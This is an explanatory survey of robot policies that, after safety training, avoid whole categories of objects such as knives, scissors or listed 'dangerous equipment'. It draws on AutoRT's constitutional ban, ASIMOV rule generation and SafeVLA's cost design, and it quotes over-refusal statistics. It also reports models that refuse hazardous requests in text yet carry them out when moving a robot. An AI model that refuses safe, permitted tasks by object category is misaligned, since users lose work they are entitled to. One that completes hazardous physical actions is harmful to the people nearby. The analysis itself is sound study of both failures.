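# Robot policies that avoid whole categories of objects after safety training

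## What it means for a robot to avoid an object instead of a danger

Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language can now handle household objects, some of which can hurt people. Safety training is the part of a robot's training meant to prevent this, and it can fail in two ways. The robot may still do something dangerous when asked, or it may stop doing harmless tasks because they involve an object that is sometimes dangerous.

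Someone might ask a kitchen robot to put a knife in a drawer or to hand the knife blade-first to a child. Other requests might be to carry a glass along a clear path or set it down on the edge of a table, and to pour water into a cup or over a power strip. Both requests in each pair involve the same object and much of the same movement. The danger comes from the relation between the object and something else: the blade and the child's hand, the glass and the drop to the floor, or the water and the electric current.

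A well-trained robot carries out the three harmless requests and declines the three dangerous ones. A robot that avoids all knives, glasses and water also declines the dangerous ones, so both robots would get a perfect score on a test of only dangerous requests.

A robot shows category avoidance when it declines or fails to use an object because of the kind of object it is, even though the requested use is safe and within the robot's ability. A robot may also leave a knife on the counter because the requested use is unsafe or beyond its ability, and these causes call for different fixes.

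### Policies, rewards and costs

Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns the camera image into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands for the arm and gripper. The whole network is a policy, the rule that selects the robot's next action from what it observes.

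Most VLAs learn by imitation. They train on recordings of finished tasks, which makes the recorded action more probable at each step. Nothing in this procedure marks a task as a bad idea. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) points out that such data contain no example in which the policy should hold still.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The robot tries things, usually in simulation, and receives a reward, a number that goes up when it does the task well. Designers who care about safety can add a cost, a separate number that goes up when it does something forbidden. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the two together: the policy maximizes reward while its expected cost stays under a set limit, the cost budget. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, brought this formulation to VLAs. With a single cost it reads

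$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, b is the budget, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

A common way to enforce the budget is to train the policy to maximize its reward minus its cost times a weight called the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises during training while the policy exceeds its budget and falls otherwise. Suppose that putting the knife away earns 10 points and that touching it incurs one unit of cost. The robot nets 6 points from the chore when the multiplier is 4 but loses 2 when it is 12, so at 12 it does better by leaving the knife where it is.

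Whether a robot learns to avoid an object or a danger depends largely on what triggers the penalty in training. A category-level penalty applies whenever the robot touches an object on a list, whatever it does with it, so putting a knife in a drawer incurs the same penalty as moving it toward a child. An interaction-level penalty applies to a dangerous relation, such as a blade moving close to a person, so the robot can put the knife in the drawer without penalty.

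### Three sources of the same behavior

A robot whose standing instructions forbid handling sharp objects is following a rule when it declines to put a knife in a drawer. The rule may be too broad, or it may be sensible for a robot with an unreliable grip, but any fault lies in the rule.

A cost applied to a whole category of objects has the same effect without any words. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, attach a cost to interactions with "dangerous equipment", such as active stovetops and exposed wiring, which they say requires strict avoidance. A policy that learns to avoid such equipment meets its specification.

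Only the third source is a generalization error. Here the designers attached the cost to the use, and the policy learned to stay away from the category anyway. Researchers call the general phenomenon shortcut learning. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) splits what the robot observes into a causal feature u, which should determine the action, and a shortcut feature v, which merely accompanies it in the training data. For an ideal policy, v makes no difference once u is known:

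$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$$

In the knife example, u would be the blade's position relative to a person and v the presence of a knife. If nearly every knife in training appeared in a dangerous scene, both features would predict the safety cost, and v may well be easier to learn. The paper's own example of a shortcut is a background texture, so applying the idea to safety costs is an inference.

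Real robots do learn such shortcuts. *CUPID* (2025) tested a robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to go with the horizontal pull. The trained policy often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when there was a book on top, and that book fell. The policy's success rate was 44%, and it rose to 84% after the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data. A policy that can learn "white background" in place of "nothing on top" could plausibly learn "knife" in place of "knife near a hand", though the experiment involved neither safety training nor dangerous objects.

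All three sources can produce exactly the same behavior at the counter, so identifying the source requires reading the robot's rules and cost function as well as watching it. The right fix depends on the source. Extra training scenes in which knives are used safely might correct a shortcut, but they will do little for a robot whose cost function penalizes every touch.

### Other reasons to leave a knife on the counter

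The robot may simply be unable to pick up the knife. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model controlling a low-cost arm attempted the hazard in all 15 trials of hazardous requests. It completed the harm in four and gave up on the rest because of manipulation problems. It never completed the knife task, putting a knife in a toy basket, so someone who saw only that score might mistake inability for caution. To rule out inability, a tester can run the same policy as it was before safety training, or ask for the same movement in a harmless setting. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of tasks matched in this second way.

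Some safety measures make a robot overly cautious around every object. Runtime safety filters, which override risky commands while the robot is moving, can hurt performance by intervening too conservatively, according to *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025). A robot that moves past a knife block and a loaf of bread equally slowly is reacting to obstacles in general rather than to knives. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses separate sets of tasks to test whether a robot steers clear of clutter and human hands and whether a model recognizes unsafe instructions.

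*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that follows models from chat to robot control, includes a knife task whose harmless control has a wooden spoon on the board in place of the knife. A robot that moves the spoon but will not touch the knife is responding to something about the knife. This comparison doesn't show whether the robot would do something safe with a knife, which would require a test that keeps the knife but removes the danger. Another version of the task comes closer to this by adding a clear strip of worktop where the robot could put the knife down safely.

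A refusal can also be justified. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) had language models control a two-armed robot and asked them to put a screwdriver into a toaster. When GPT-6 Astra commanded the robot's joints directly, it refused in half of its trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. This is arguably caution, since the reason for refusing depends on the toaster's condition. If the model still refused when the plug was clearly visible on the counter, avoidance of toasters would be the better explanation.

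A robot can also be careful without refusing. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) separates requests that a robot should reject, such as putting a metal cup in the microwave, from requests it can make safe by moving differently, such as placing a coffee cup next to a laptop. Its tests also include safe variants to catch unnecessary intervention. A robot that will not bring coffee anywhere near a desk fails at a task it could have done safely by taking a better path.

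### What avoidance looks like

A language model that plans chores can refuse in words, but a VLA of the kind described above outputs only movements, so it can refuse only through what the arm does. The arm may stay still, take a long detour around the knife block, bring a spoon when asked for a knife, or reach toward the knife and draw back. Chen and colleagues deliberately train this last response with refusal trajectories, demonstrations in which the robot withdraws instead of completing a dangerous instruction. If this response spread to safe requests, the robot would approach the knife, return to its resting position and leave the drawer empty.

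A plain success rate counts all of this as failure. Jang and colleagues count an episode as a non-start only if the arm stays within 5 cm of its starting position, touches nothing and completes nothing. They treat movement without contact and contact without completion as separate outcomes. A test for category avoidance would ideally also record which object the gripper touched, since a robot that fetches the wrong utensil can look like one that tried to fetch the right one and fumbled.

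When the avoidance begins also matters, because a robot that stops halfway through a task is already holding something. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary policy begin a prohibited task in simulation and then handed control to a policy trained to suppress that task. Some of the retrained policies left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was carrying. If the robot were carrying a knife or a glass, stopping partway could be more dangerous than finishing the task.

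### How little anyone has measured

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a VLA for safety and then counted how often it fails to carry out safe requests involving each type of object, though a few experiments come close.

Liu and colleagues ran perhaps the most telling experiment. They took a VLA that could do a range of simulated tabletop tasks, prohibited one task, and trained the policy to hold still whenever that task came up. When the training data contained only the prohibited task, success on the permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to zero in one group of tasks and from 94.2% to zero in another. When the data also included demonstrations of the permitted tasks, success on them was 96.9% and 93.1%, and the policy still almost never completed the prohibited one. Training only on examples of stopping can therefore make a policy fail at permitted tasks too,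 and adding demonstrations of those tasks largely prevents this. The experiment used one training seed and no physical robot, and it did not sort the lost tasks by object. It shows a general loss of ability, and avoiding knives would be a milder, more selective failure of a similar kind.

Chen and colleagues compared success on safe tasks before and after refusal training and found that the average success rate on a real robot arm was almost unchanged. In some of their pairs, however, the object changes along with the danger. In *RoboShackles* (2026), safety training strongly suppressed unsafe actions and lowered some scores on ordinary manipulation. Overall scores like these cannot show whether robots do worse with particular kinds of object.

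Removing a skill can also damage neighboring skills when no safety training is involved. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, removed single skills from a VLA by subtracting the weight change that came from learning each skill. They could remove five skills cleanly enough to study further. After these removals, the remaining skills kept 52% of their earlier success on average, and each removal seriously harmed at least one skill with no obvious connection to the removed one.

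Training a policy to hold still can also generalize too narrowly. Jang and colleagues trained a VLA to stay put when the instruction was empty or meaningless. Afterwards it completed no tasks on such inputs, but when an instruction named an object that was not in the scene, it started moving every time and completed some other task in 66–70% of episodes. By their account, the policy had learned to recognize the wording of meaningless instructions rather than to judge whether a task was possible. Such wording is a surface cue, and the policy's error was to act when it should have stayed still. No one has yet tested whether a surface cue in the image, such as the shape of a blade, would make a policy act too little.

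Over-refusal, a model's refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, averaged 11.9% across the 72 language models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) and reached 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures describe models responding to instructions for a care robot, not VLAs moving an arm, and refusal rates can differ widely between the two. In simulated trials by Sun and colleagues, models that refused 73% of harmful requests in text refused only 18–25% once they controlled the robot. Refusals of harmless requests may fall in the same way, so a robot's category avoidance has to be measured on the robot.

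## A written ban: Google DeepMind's rule against sharp objects

The simplest way to make a robot avoid a whole category of objects is to write a rule against touching them. Google DeepMind did this with AutoRT, a system it introduced in January 2024 to collect training data with a fleet of robots in office buildings. One of AutoRT's rules reads: "This robot shall not interact with objects that are sharp, such as a knife."

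Robot learning needs recordings of many different tasks, and there are too few people to operate every robot by remote control. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) therefore used language models to propose the tasks. Over seven months, its 53 robots collected 77,000 episodes, with one person typically supervising three to five at a time.

### How the screening worked

A robot drove up to a scene such as a cluttered desk. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, described the scene and listed five objects in it, and a language model proposed tasks involving them. Its prompt contained a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English. A language model then checked each proposed task against the same rules. It either rejected the task and gave a reason, or assigned it to a human operator, a scripted grasping routine or a VLA called RT-2. The system picked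 at random from the tasks that weren't rejected.

The constitution opened with an adaptation of the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Rule S1 barred tasks involving people, animals or other living things, S2 barred sharp objects, and S3 barred electrical objects such as computers and tablets. Two more rules covered the robot's physical limits, barring it from lifting anything heavier than a book and from doing anything that takes two arms. Ahn and colleagues based the safety rules on what their robots could do at the time.

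S2 and S3 apply no matter what the robot does with the object, so they rule out many harmless chores. In one test scene, a language model proposed five tasks involving a pair of scissors: cutting paper, cutting string, opening a package, miming a cut and arranging the scissors neatly on the table. A filter without the constitution accepted all five, while one with it rejected them all under S2. Read literally, S3 would also stop a robot from unplugging a lamp or moving a laptop away from a spilled drink.

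The rules did not make clear exactly which objects they covered. The filter's prompt included worked examples that accept putting beans into a coffee grinder, which is normally an electrical object, and watering plants, which are living things.

### What the filter rejected

The researchers judged 31 of a sample of 259 proposed tasks unsafe or infeasible, and the filter rejected 17 of those. Their totals before and after filtering imply that it also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, or about 12%, so most of the tasks it rejected were acceptable.

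Ahn and colleagues argue that rejecting too many tasks is better than rejecting too few, which is easy to defend on these numbers. The filter rejected 28 good tasks and 17 bad ones, which is worthwhile if avoiding one bad task matters more than keeping about 1.6 good ones. Human operators rejected the 14 bad tasks that got through the filter.

The 12% figure is little help in judging the ban on sharp objects, because the researchers did not break it down by rule and seem to have counted harmless uses of scissors as unsafe. In a separate test, they set up five scenes containing people, lifelike toy animals and sharp items, and prompted a language model to suggest bad tasks. They scored 13 of its 49 suggestions as safe and feasible. The filter with the constitution kept all 13 and rejected 34 of the other 36. Cutting paper with scissors was apparently one of the rejected suggestions, so the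 researchers must have scored it as unsafe or infeasible. A score that treats any contact with scissors as a violation cannot measure how many harmless tasks the ban prevents.

Applying the rules twice also removed some safe tasks. When the prompt that generated the tasks already included the constitution, 35 of 50 proposals were safe. The second check then removed 10 of the 15 unsuitable tasks and 10 of the 35 safe ones.

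A ban like this could affect later robots that never receive the rule. AutoRT was meant to produce training data, and its staff also cleared the rooms of objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle. A policy trained on those recordings would get little practice with knives or scissors and might fail at safe tasks involving them for lack of skill. Ahn and colleagues did not test this.

### The case for a blanket ban

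The ban did little to hinder AutoRT's work, because its robots were there to collect varied data and could pick up a sponge instead of scissors. A household robot whose owner asks it to put away a knife can't fulfill the request by picking up something else.

Suppose that using a knife successfully is worth V, that an accident costs H, and that the chance of an accident is p. Attempting the task is worth V − pH on average, and refusing is worth nothing, so refusing is better when

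$$p > \frac{V}{H}$$

If V is 1 and H is 1,000, the robot should refuse whenever the chance of an accident exceeds one in a thousand. A clumsy robot could easily exceed that. RT-2 succeeded in only 4.7% of its AutoRT episodes, while human operators succeeded in 82%. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one in 500 failed attempts with a knife injured someone. RT-2 would then cause an injury about once in 525 attempts, and a human operator about once in 2,800. At those rates the ban makes sense for RT-2 but is too strict for the operators, and AutoRT applied it to both.

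Randolph Nesse, a physician known for work on evolutionary medicine, made a similar argument about the body's defenses and called it the smoke detector principle. Panic and vomiting do little harm compared with being eaten or poisoned, so a well-adjusted defense will often go off when nothing is wrong. People tolerate smoke detectors that react to burnt toast for the same reason. By this argument, frequent false refusals don't show that a safety rule is badly designed.

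A smoke detector responds to smoke, whereas S2 is more like an alarm that goes off whenever there is a stove in the room. Nesse's principle supports acting on weak evidence of danger, but S2 applies even when there is evidence that a particular use is safe.

### When the robot can tell safe uses from dangerous ones

The calculation above uses one value of p for every knife task. A robot that can distinguish between uses needs a separate estimate for each. Imagine 1,000 requests involving knives, of which 990 carry a one in 10,000 chance of an accident and 10 carry a one in 10 chance. With V = 1 and H = 1,000, the totals are:

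| What the robot does | Value of completed tasks | Expected cost of accidents | Net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carries out every request | 1,000 | 1,099 | −99 |
| Refuses every request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries out only the 990 safer requests | 990 | 99 | 891 |

A robot that cannot tell dangerous requests from safe ones should refuse them all, but if it can tell them apart, the same ban loses 891 units of value. Each dangerous request it mistakes for a safe one loses 99 units on average, so even a robot with imperfect judgment does better than the ban if it catches at least two of the ten dangerous requests.

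These results depend heavily on how much harm an accident is assumed to do. If that harm is set at 10,000 instead of 1,000, the safer requests only break even and the ban loses nothing. A defender of the ban can also question whether the risk is as low as one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 attempts without an accident, equal to roughly two-fifths of all the episodes AutoRT collected.

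Refusing to handle a sharp object can, however, leave a person in danger. If a knife is lying within a toddler's reach, a robot that follows S2 has to leave it there. Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction, but Ahn and colleagues dropped that clause, partly because their robots could do so little.

### Rules generated from data

In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team that included two of AutoRT's researchers published *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025). They argued that a handwritten constitution like AutoRT's is poorly suited to the many unusual situations a robot might meet. The team created a set of safety questions, the ASIMOV benchmark, and a method for generating more detailed rules from the same material.

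For one part of the benchmark, the researchers started with ordinary photographs taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. A vision-language model suggested a hazard to add to each scene, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for each edited photograph. For each context, it wrote instructions with desirable, neutral and undesirable results, along with rules to prevent the undesirable ones.

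Whether a robot should use a chainsaw depends on the context. Cutting a leg off a table may be desirable for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Swinging the chainsaw around is undesirable. One of the generated rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being", which still allows a robot to cut wood, whereas a ban on sharp objects would prevent even the demolition robot from using the chainsaw.

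Other generated rules were as broad as S2. One told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues note that people could delete that rule, or keep it where it might be wanted, such as in a healthcare facility.

The researchers also automated the search for exceptions. A language model generates a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, then amends the rule to handle it. The process can repeat until the model finds no more such situations. In the researchers' example, a robot forbidden to injure a human refuses to perform life-saving surgery, and the amended rule requires it to minimize harm. If S2 went through this process, the knife near the toddler might prompt an exception for moving sharp objects out of reach.

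### Did the finer rules work better?

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, without moving any robots. The model judged whether instructions were undesirable or violated its constitution. The alignment rate is the share of its answers that matched human judgments. In a second test, also without robot movement, they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution it had.

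| Rules in the prompt | Alignment, normal test | Alignment, good and bad swapped |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In the normal test, the improvement over having no rules is only about four points, and the comparison is uneven because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question about whether an instruction was undesirable. The 128-rule constitution also had the highest average score of the 339, so its advantage would probably shrink on new questions.

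Before amendment, the 32 generated rules did worse than no rules. Five rounds of amendment fixed that, which fits the idea that the original rules were too rigid. But amendment didn't help every constitution. Ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws in the normal test from 85.1% to 81.5%.

The test in which good and bad were swapped gives some support to blunt rules. A two-line constitution called "Theory of Mind: Good Person" scored 88.8% in the normal test after one amendment, but only 61.3% in the swapped one. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules, such as one against leaving a fenced area, are more robust because applying them takes less moral judgment. A ban on knives has the same advantage, since even a model with corrupted values can recognize a knife.

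Alignment combines two errors, flagging a safe instruction as dangerous and passing a dangerous one as safe. None of these scores is a false refusal rate, the share of safe requests that a system refuses or blocks. If half the instructions were safe, a model with 87.7% alignment could have wrongly flagged none of the safe ones, or almost a quarter of them.

The examples of wrongly flagged instructions come from a live video demonstration in which a user asked whether the tool on the left could be used on whatever was on the cutting board. When the tool was a knife, the model gave a violation score of 0% for a banana and 92% for a hand. S2 cannot make this distinction. But in another trial the model flagged cutting a banana on the grounds that it was "fragile", and cutting an egg on the grounds that it was a living thing. The researchers consider the banana a failure of common sense and the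 egg a moral question on which people disagree. A rule about fragile or living things can therefore exclude safe uses of a knife even if it doesn't mention knives.

### Gemini robots in 2026

Google DeepMind's newer robots respond to some dangers as they arise. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a model that plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to a VLA. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume work only once the area was clear. The stop depended on the person's distance from the robot, whatever the robot was handling.

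In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking gives the robot an alternative to attempting or refusing a doubtful task. If a completed task is worth 1 and the inconvenience of a question to the user counts as −0.1, asking is better than refusing whenever more than one in ten doubtful requests turns out to be safe, assuming the person answers correctly and the remaining risk is negligible.

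Google DeepMind also relies on several layers of protection. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Extra layers reduce the chance of an accident, which weakens the case for banning whole categories of objects. They can also increase refusals. Three layers that each independently blocked 5% of safe requests would together block about 14%. Neither of the July 2026 announcements gives a false refusal rate for the new models.

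## A cost for touching: dangerous equipment in SafeVLA

AutoRT's ban on sharp objects was a written rule that a language model applied before a robot moved. SafeVLA, a training method that Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, builds a similar ban into the policy's training. The robot incurs a cost when it disturbs anything on a list of dangerous equipment, and it gradually learns to reduce this cost. Engineers would have to retrain the policy to undo what it learned, whereas they can remove a written rule by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

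Other costs in SafeVLA depend on what the robot does to the objects around it. SafeVLA therefore has both a category-level cost and something close to an interaction-level cost.

### Errands in simulated homes

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their robot entirely in simulation, using 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects. The robot has one camera facing forward and another pointed at its arm. At each step it takes one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm, turning, moving the arm or picking something up.

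The benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three kinds of task. In Safety-ObjNav, the robot has to find a named object in the house and go to it. In Safety-PickUp, it starts in front of a surface and has to pick up a named object. Safety-Fetch combines the two. The robot has at most 600 steps and earns a reward only if it succeeds.

The researchers started from SPOC, a VLA that had learned household tasks by imitating expert recordings, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. They mainly compare the result with FLaRe, which trains the same starting policy to succeed at the tasks but has no safety cost, so the comparison gives a rough idea of what the costs did.

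### Five conditions that incur a cost

SafeVLA checks five conditions, or predicates, each of which is either true or false:

| Predicate | What incurs the cost |
|---|---|
| Corner | Colliding with something in a confined space |
| Blind spot | Colliding with an object that the robot saw earlier but cannot see now |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing an object in a crowded group |
| Critical point | Disturbing an object that was already unstable |
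| Dangerous equipment | Disturbing an object on a list |

The pseudocode for dangerous equipment goes through the objects whose state has just changed and marks the step unsafe if the robot is touching one that is on the dangerous equipment list. The examples given for the list are gas, a handsaw, a grenade and an arrow. Hanging a handsaw on its hook therefore incurs the same cost per step as swinging it at someone. The pseudocode also doesn't check whether a stovetop is on.

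This cost applies to the whole category of dangerous equipment, although its formal definition allows finer distinctions. The definition has separate parts for whether dangerous equipment is present, whether an action involves it, and whether that interaction is unsafe. A designer could use the last part to distinguish hanging up a saw from swinging it, but Zhang and colleagues treat every interaction as unsafe.

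The fragile-collection predicate sorts movable objects into clusters by position, without using a list, then checks whether the robot is touching a clustered object whose state has changed. A robot can pick up a glass that stands alone without incurring this cost, but not if it knocks over a row of other glasses on the way. This is closer to an interaction-level cost, though still crude. The pseudocode measures crowding rather than fragility, so a heap of cushions could count. It also doesn't exempt the object the robot is supposed to pick up, even though the written definition concerns damage to surrounding items.

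To find critical points, the simulator gives each object a push of 0.2 newtons, records which ones move, and puts everything back. The robot incurs a cost if it disturbs an unstable object. The researchers' example is a knife balanced on the edge of a table. Here the cost depends on the knife's position, so a spoon in the same position would be treated the same way.

The costs also differ in how often they apply. SafeVLA assigns a cost of 1 for each step of contact with dangerous equipment. For fragile collections, critical points and blind spots, it assigns a cost of 1 only at the last step of the unsafe sequence. Carrying a handsaw carefully for 20 steps could therefore cost 20, while a single sequence that knocks a row of glasses to the floor costs 1.

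### The budget and the multiplier

The training procedure adds the five costs together at each step. To set the budget, the researchers took the cost at which FLaRe had settled after training, 11.5982 per navigation task, and allowed SafeVLA 20% of it, or about 2.32. They then alternated between updating the policy and updating the Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k}\,\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}_R(\theta_k) - \lambda_k\,\mathcal{L}_C(\theta_k)\big]$$

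$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,\big(J_C(\theta_k) - b\big)$$

Here θ are the policy's parameters, k counts the updates, and η and α set the size of each step. The loss L_R falls when the policy favors actions that earn more reward than expected, and L_C falls when it favors actions that incur more cost than expected. The policy update therefore lowers L_R and raises L_C. J_C is the average cost of an episode, and b is the budget. The multiplier cannot go below zero.

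The multiplier starts at 0.001, and α is 0.035. The original SPOC policy incurs a cost of about 13.5 per navigation task, so the formula as printed would raise the multiplier to about 0.39 in a single update. If the average cost then settled at 1.85, roughly what SafeVLA achieved in testing, each update would lower the multiplier by only 0.016. An optimizer that rescales the steps would change these numbers, but the researchers report that the multiplier rises quickly at first and converges slowly.

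A multiplier can also climb higher than necessary. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports significant overshoot in preliminary experiments that updated the multipliers very often using data from older versions of the policy.

### When it pays to abandon a safe task

Suppose a robot has to put away a handsaw. The task is worth 1 and takes 20 steps of contact with the saw. Each step costs 1, even though nobody is nearby and the robot has a firm grip. Ignoring the discount on later steps, finishing the task is worth

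$$1 - 20\lambda$$

and abandoning it is worth 0. The robot does better by abandoning the task once λ exceeds 0.05. At 0.39, finishing would be worth −6.8. A slower robot that needed 100 steps would do better to give up at any multiplier above 0.01, so the cost penalizes slow, careful handling more than fast handling.

If the robot incurs a cost only for dangerous contact, such as moving the saw's teeth toward a person, then putting the saw away safely has no cost and is worth 1 whether the multiplier is 0.05, 0.39 or 100. A higher multiplier penalizes dangerous uses of the saw more heavily but creates no incentive to leave it on the bench.

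Avoidance of a whole category might even outlast the high multiplier that caused it. A policy that has stopped touching saws no longer receives the reward for putting one away, so training may not restore the behavior once the multiplier falls and the task becomes worthwhile again. SafeVLA's training gave no bonus for trying varied actions, which could have made recovery less likely. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

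Avoiding the listed equipment may not have reduced the robot's reward. On the project page, the original policy pushes a cooler while looking for a bowl, drags a pitchfork while looking for a checkerboard, and runs into a harpoon on its way to a package. All three count as contact with dangerous equipment, and in each case the object is in the way. The robot should go around it, and a robot that encounters pitchforks only as obstacles can avoid them all without failing a task.

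The cooler is an odd item on a list of dangerous equipment. A list-based cost is only as sensible as its list, and a household robot trained to avoid coolers would be little help with tasks that involve them, such as getting drinks at a picnic.

### One price for bumping into walls and touching saws

The general form of SafeVLA's objective has a separate multiplier for each constraint, but the update formulas above use one multiplier for the sum of the costs. Zhang and colleagues' released code also takes a single cost limit, 2.31964 for navigation. One unit of contact with a handsaw therefore gets the same penalty as one collision with a wall, and the more common kind of violation largely determines the size of that penalty.

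Suppose one training task in 100 involves putting away the saw, and the robot also averages 12 collisions per task. If it finishes every saw task, those tasks add 20/100 = 0.2 to its average cost. The total of 12.2 far exceeds the shared budget of 2.32, so the multiplier rises past 0.05 and the robot does better to abandon the saw. This lowers the average cost by only 0.2, when meeting the budget requires a reduction of almost 10. Even if the robot never touched the saw, its collisions would raise the multiplier almost as fast.

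With separate multipliers, the outcome depends on the budget for saws. If the budget is 0.5, the average cost of 0.2 never exceeds it, so the saw's multiplier stays near zero and the robot keeps putting saws away, however often it hits the walls. If the designers instead allow 20% of the original cost, the budget is 0.04, and the robot can finish only one saw task in five without exceeding it. A separate multiplier stops collisions from affecting the penalty for touching a saw, but safe handling still counts toward the saw budget.

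*Direct Behavior Specification* uses separate multipliers of this kind. It also gives each constraint its own critic, a network that estimates future rewards or costs, so that a change in one multiplier doesn't abruptly change the scale of what the critics have to predict.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes a related simplification, the use of one multiplier for violations in all states. It calls this a "naive workaround" for problems where safety has to hold in each state. With a single multiplier, a violation carries the same penalty in an empty garage as it does next to a toddler.

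SafeVLA has no separate limit on contact with dangerous equipment, so a policy that reduces its collisions enough can touch this equipment more and still stay within the shared budget of 2.32.

### Success and cost after training

SafeVLA greatly reduced the cost of violations without lowering the overall success rate. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task. The fixed-penalty version of FLaRe subtracts each unit of cost directly from the reward.

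| Policy | Safety-ObjNav | Safety-PickUp | Safety-Fetch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPOC, before further training | 43.0%, cost 13.50 | 86.0%, cost 10.29 | 14.0%, cost 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.36 | 91.2%, cost 7.08 | 60.5%, cost 43.36 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.76 | 91.8%, cost 7.50 | 45.0%, cost 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.85 | 92.8%, cost 0.37 | 63.7%, cost 8.08 |

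The headline 83.58% cost reduction comes from adding the costs of the three tasks, so Safety-Fetch, where FLaRe's cost is by far the highest, influences it most. Success rose by about three percentage points on average.

A badly set fixed penalty can reduce task success. With the penalty fixed at 1, a single unit of cost cancels the whole reward for a task, and success on Safety-Fetch fell from 60.5% to 45%. Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that penalizing cost throughout training biases a policy toward conservative behavior in general. With SafeVLA's adjustable multiplier, however, the overall success rate did not fall.

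Success on the navigation task varied little with the budget. Zhang and colleagues also tried budgets of 10% and 50% of FLaRe's cost. Success was 82.2% with the strictest budget, 86.5% with the standard one and 86.8% with the loosest. The difference between the strictest and the loosest is about nine tasks out of 200, which could be chance. If it is real, it would be useful to know which tasks the robot failed because of the stricter budget, but the published results don't break success down by object.

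The training scenes made a larger difference. A policy that rarely comes near glasses learns little from a cost for knocking them over. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the average cost rose from 1.85 to 5.01 and the success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

It is unclear which costs produced the main results. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described only two: one for collisions that could damage the robot and one for moving or turning objects. Their sums match the totals in the final version. For SafeVLA's navigation task, for example, 1.698 and 0.156 add up to 1.854. The researchers may therefore have run the main experiments with the two original costs and sorted the violations into five predicates later. If so, the results are weaker evidence about the effects of a list of dangerous equipment.

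### Did the robot touch less dangerous equipment?

The final version also gives the average cost for each predicate:

| Predicate | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a clear improvement in all five categories, which is true in comparison with SPOC but not with FLaRe. On dangerous equipment, SafeVLA scored 0.065, more than three times the 0.020 scored by FLaRe, which had no safety cost.

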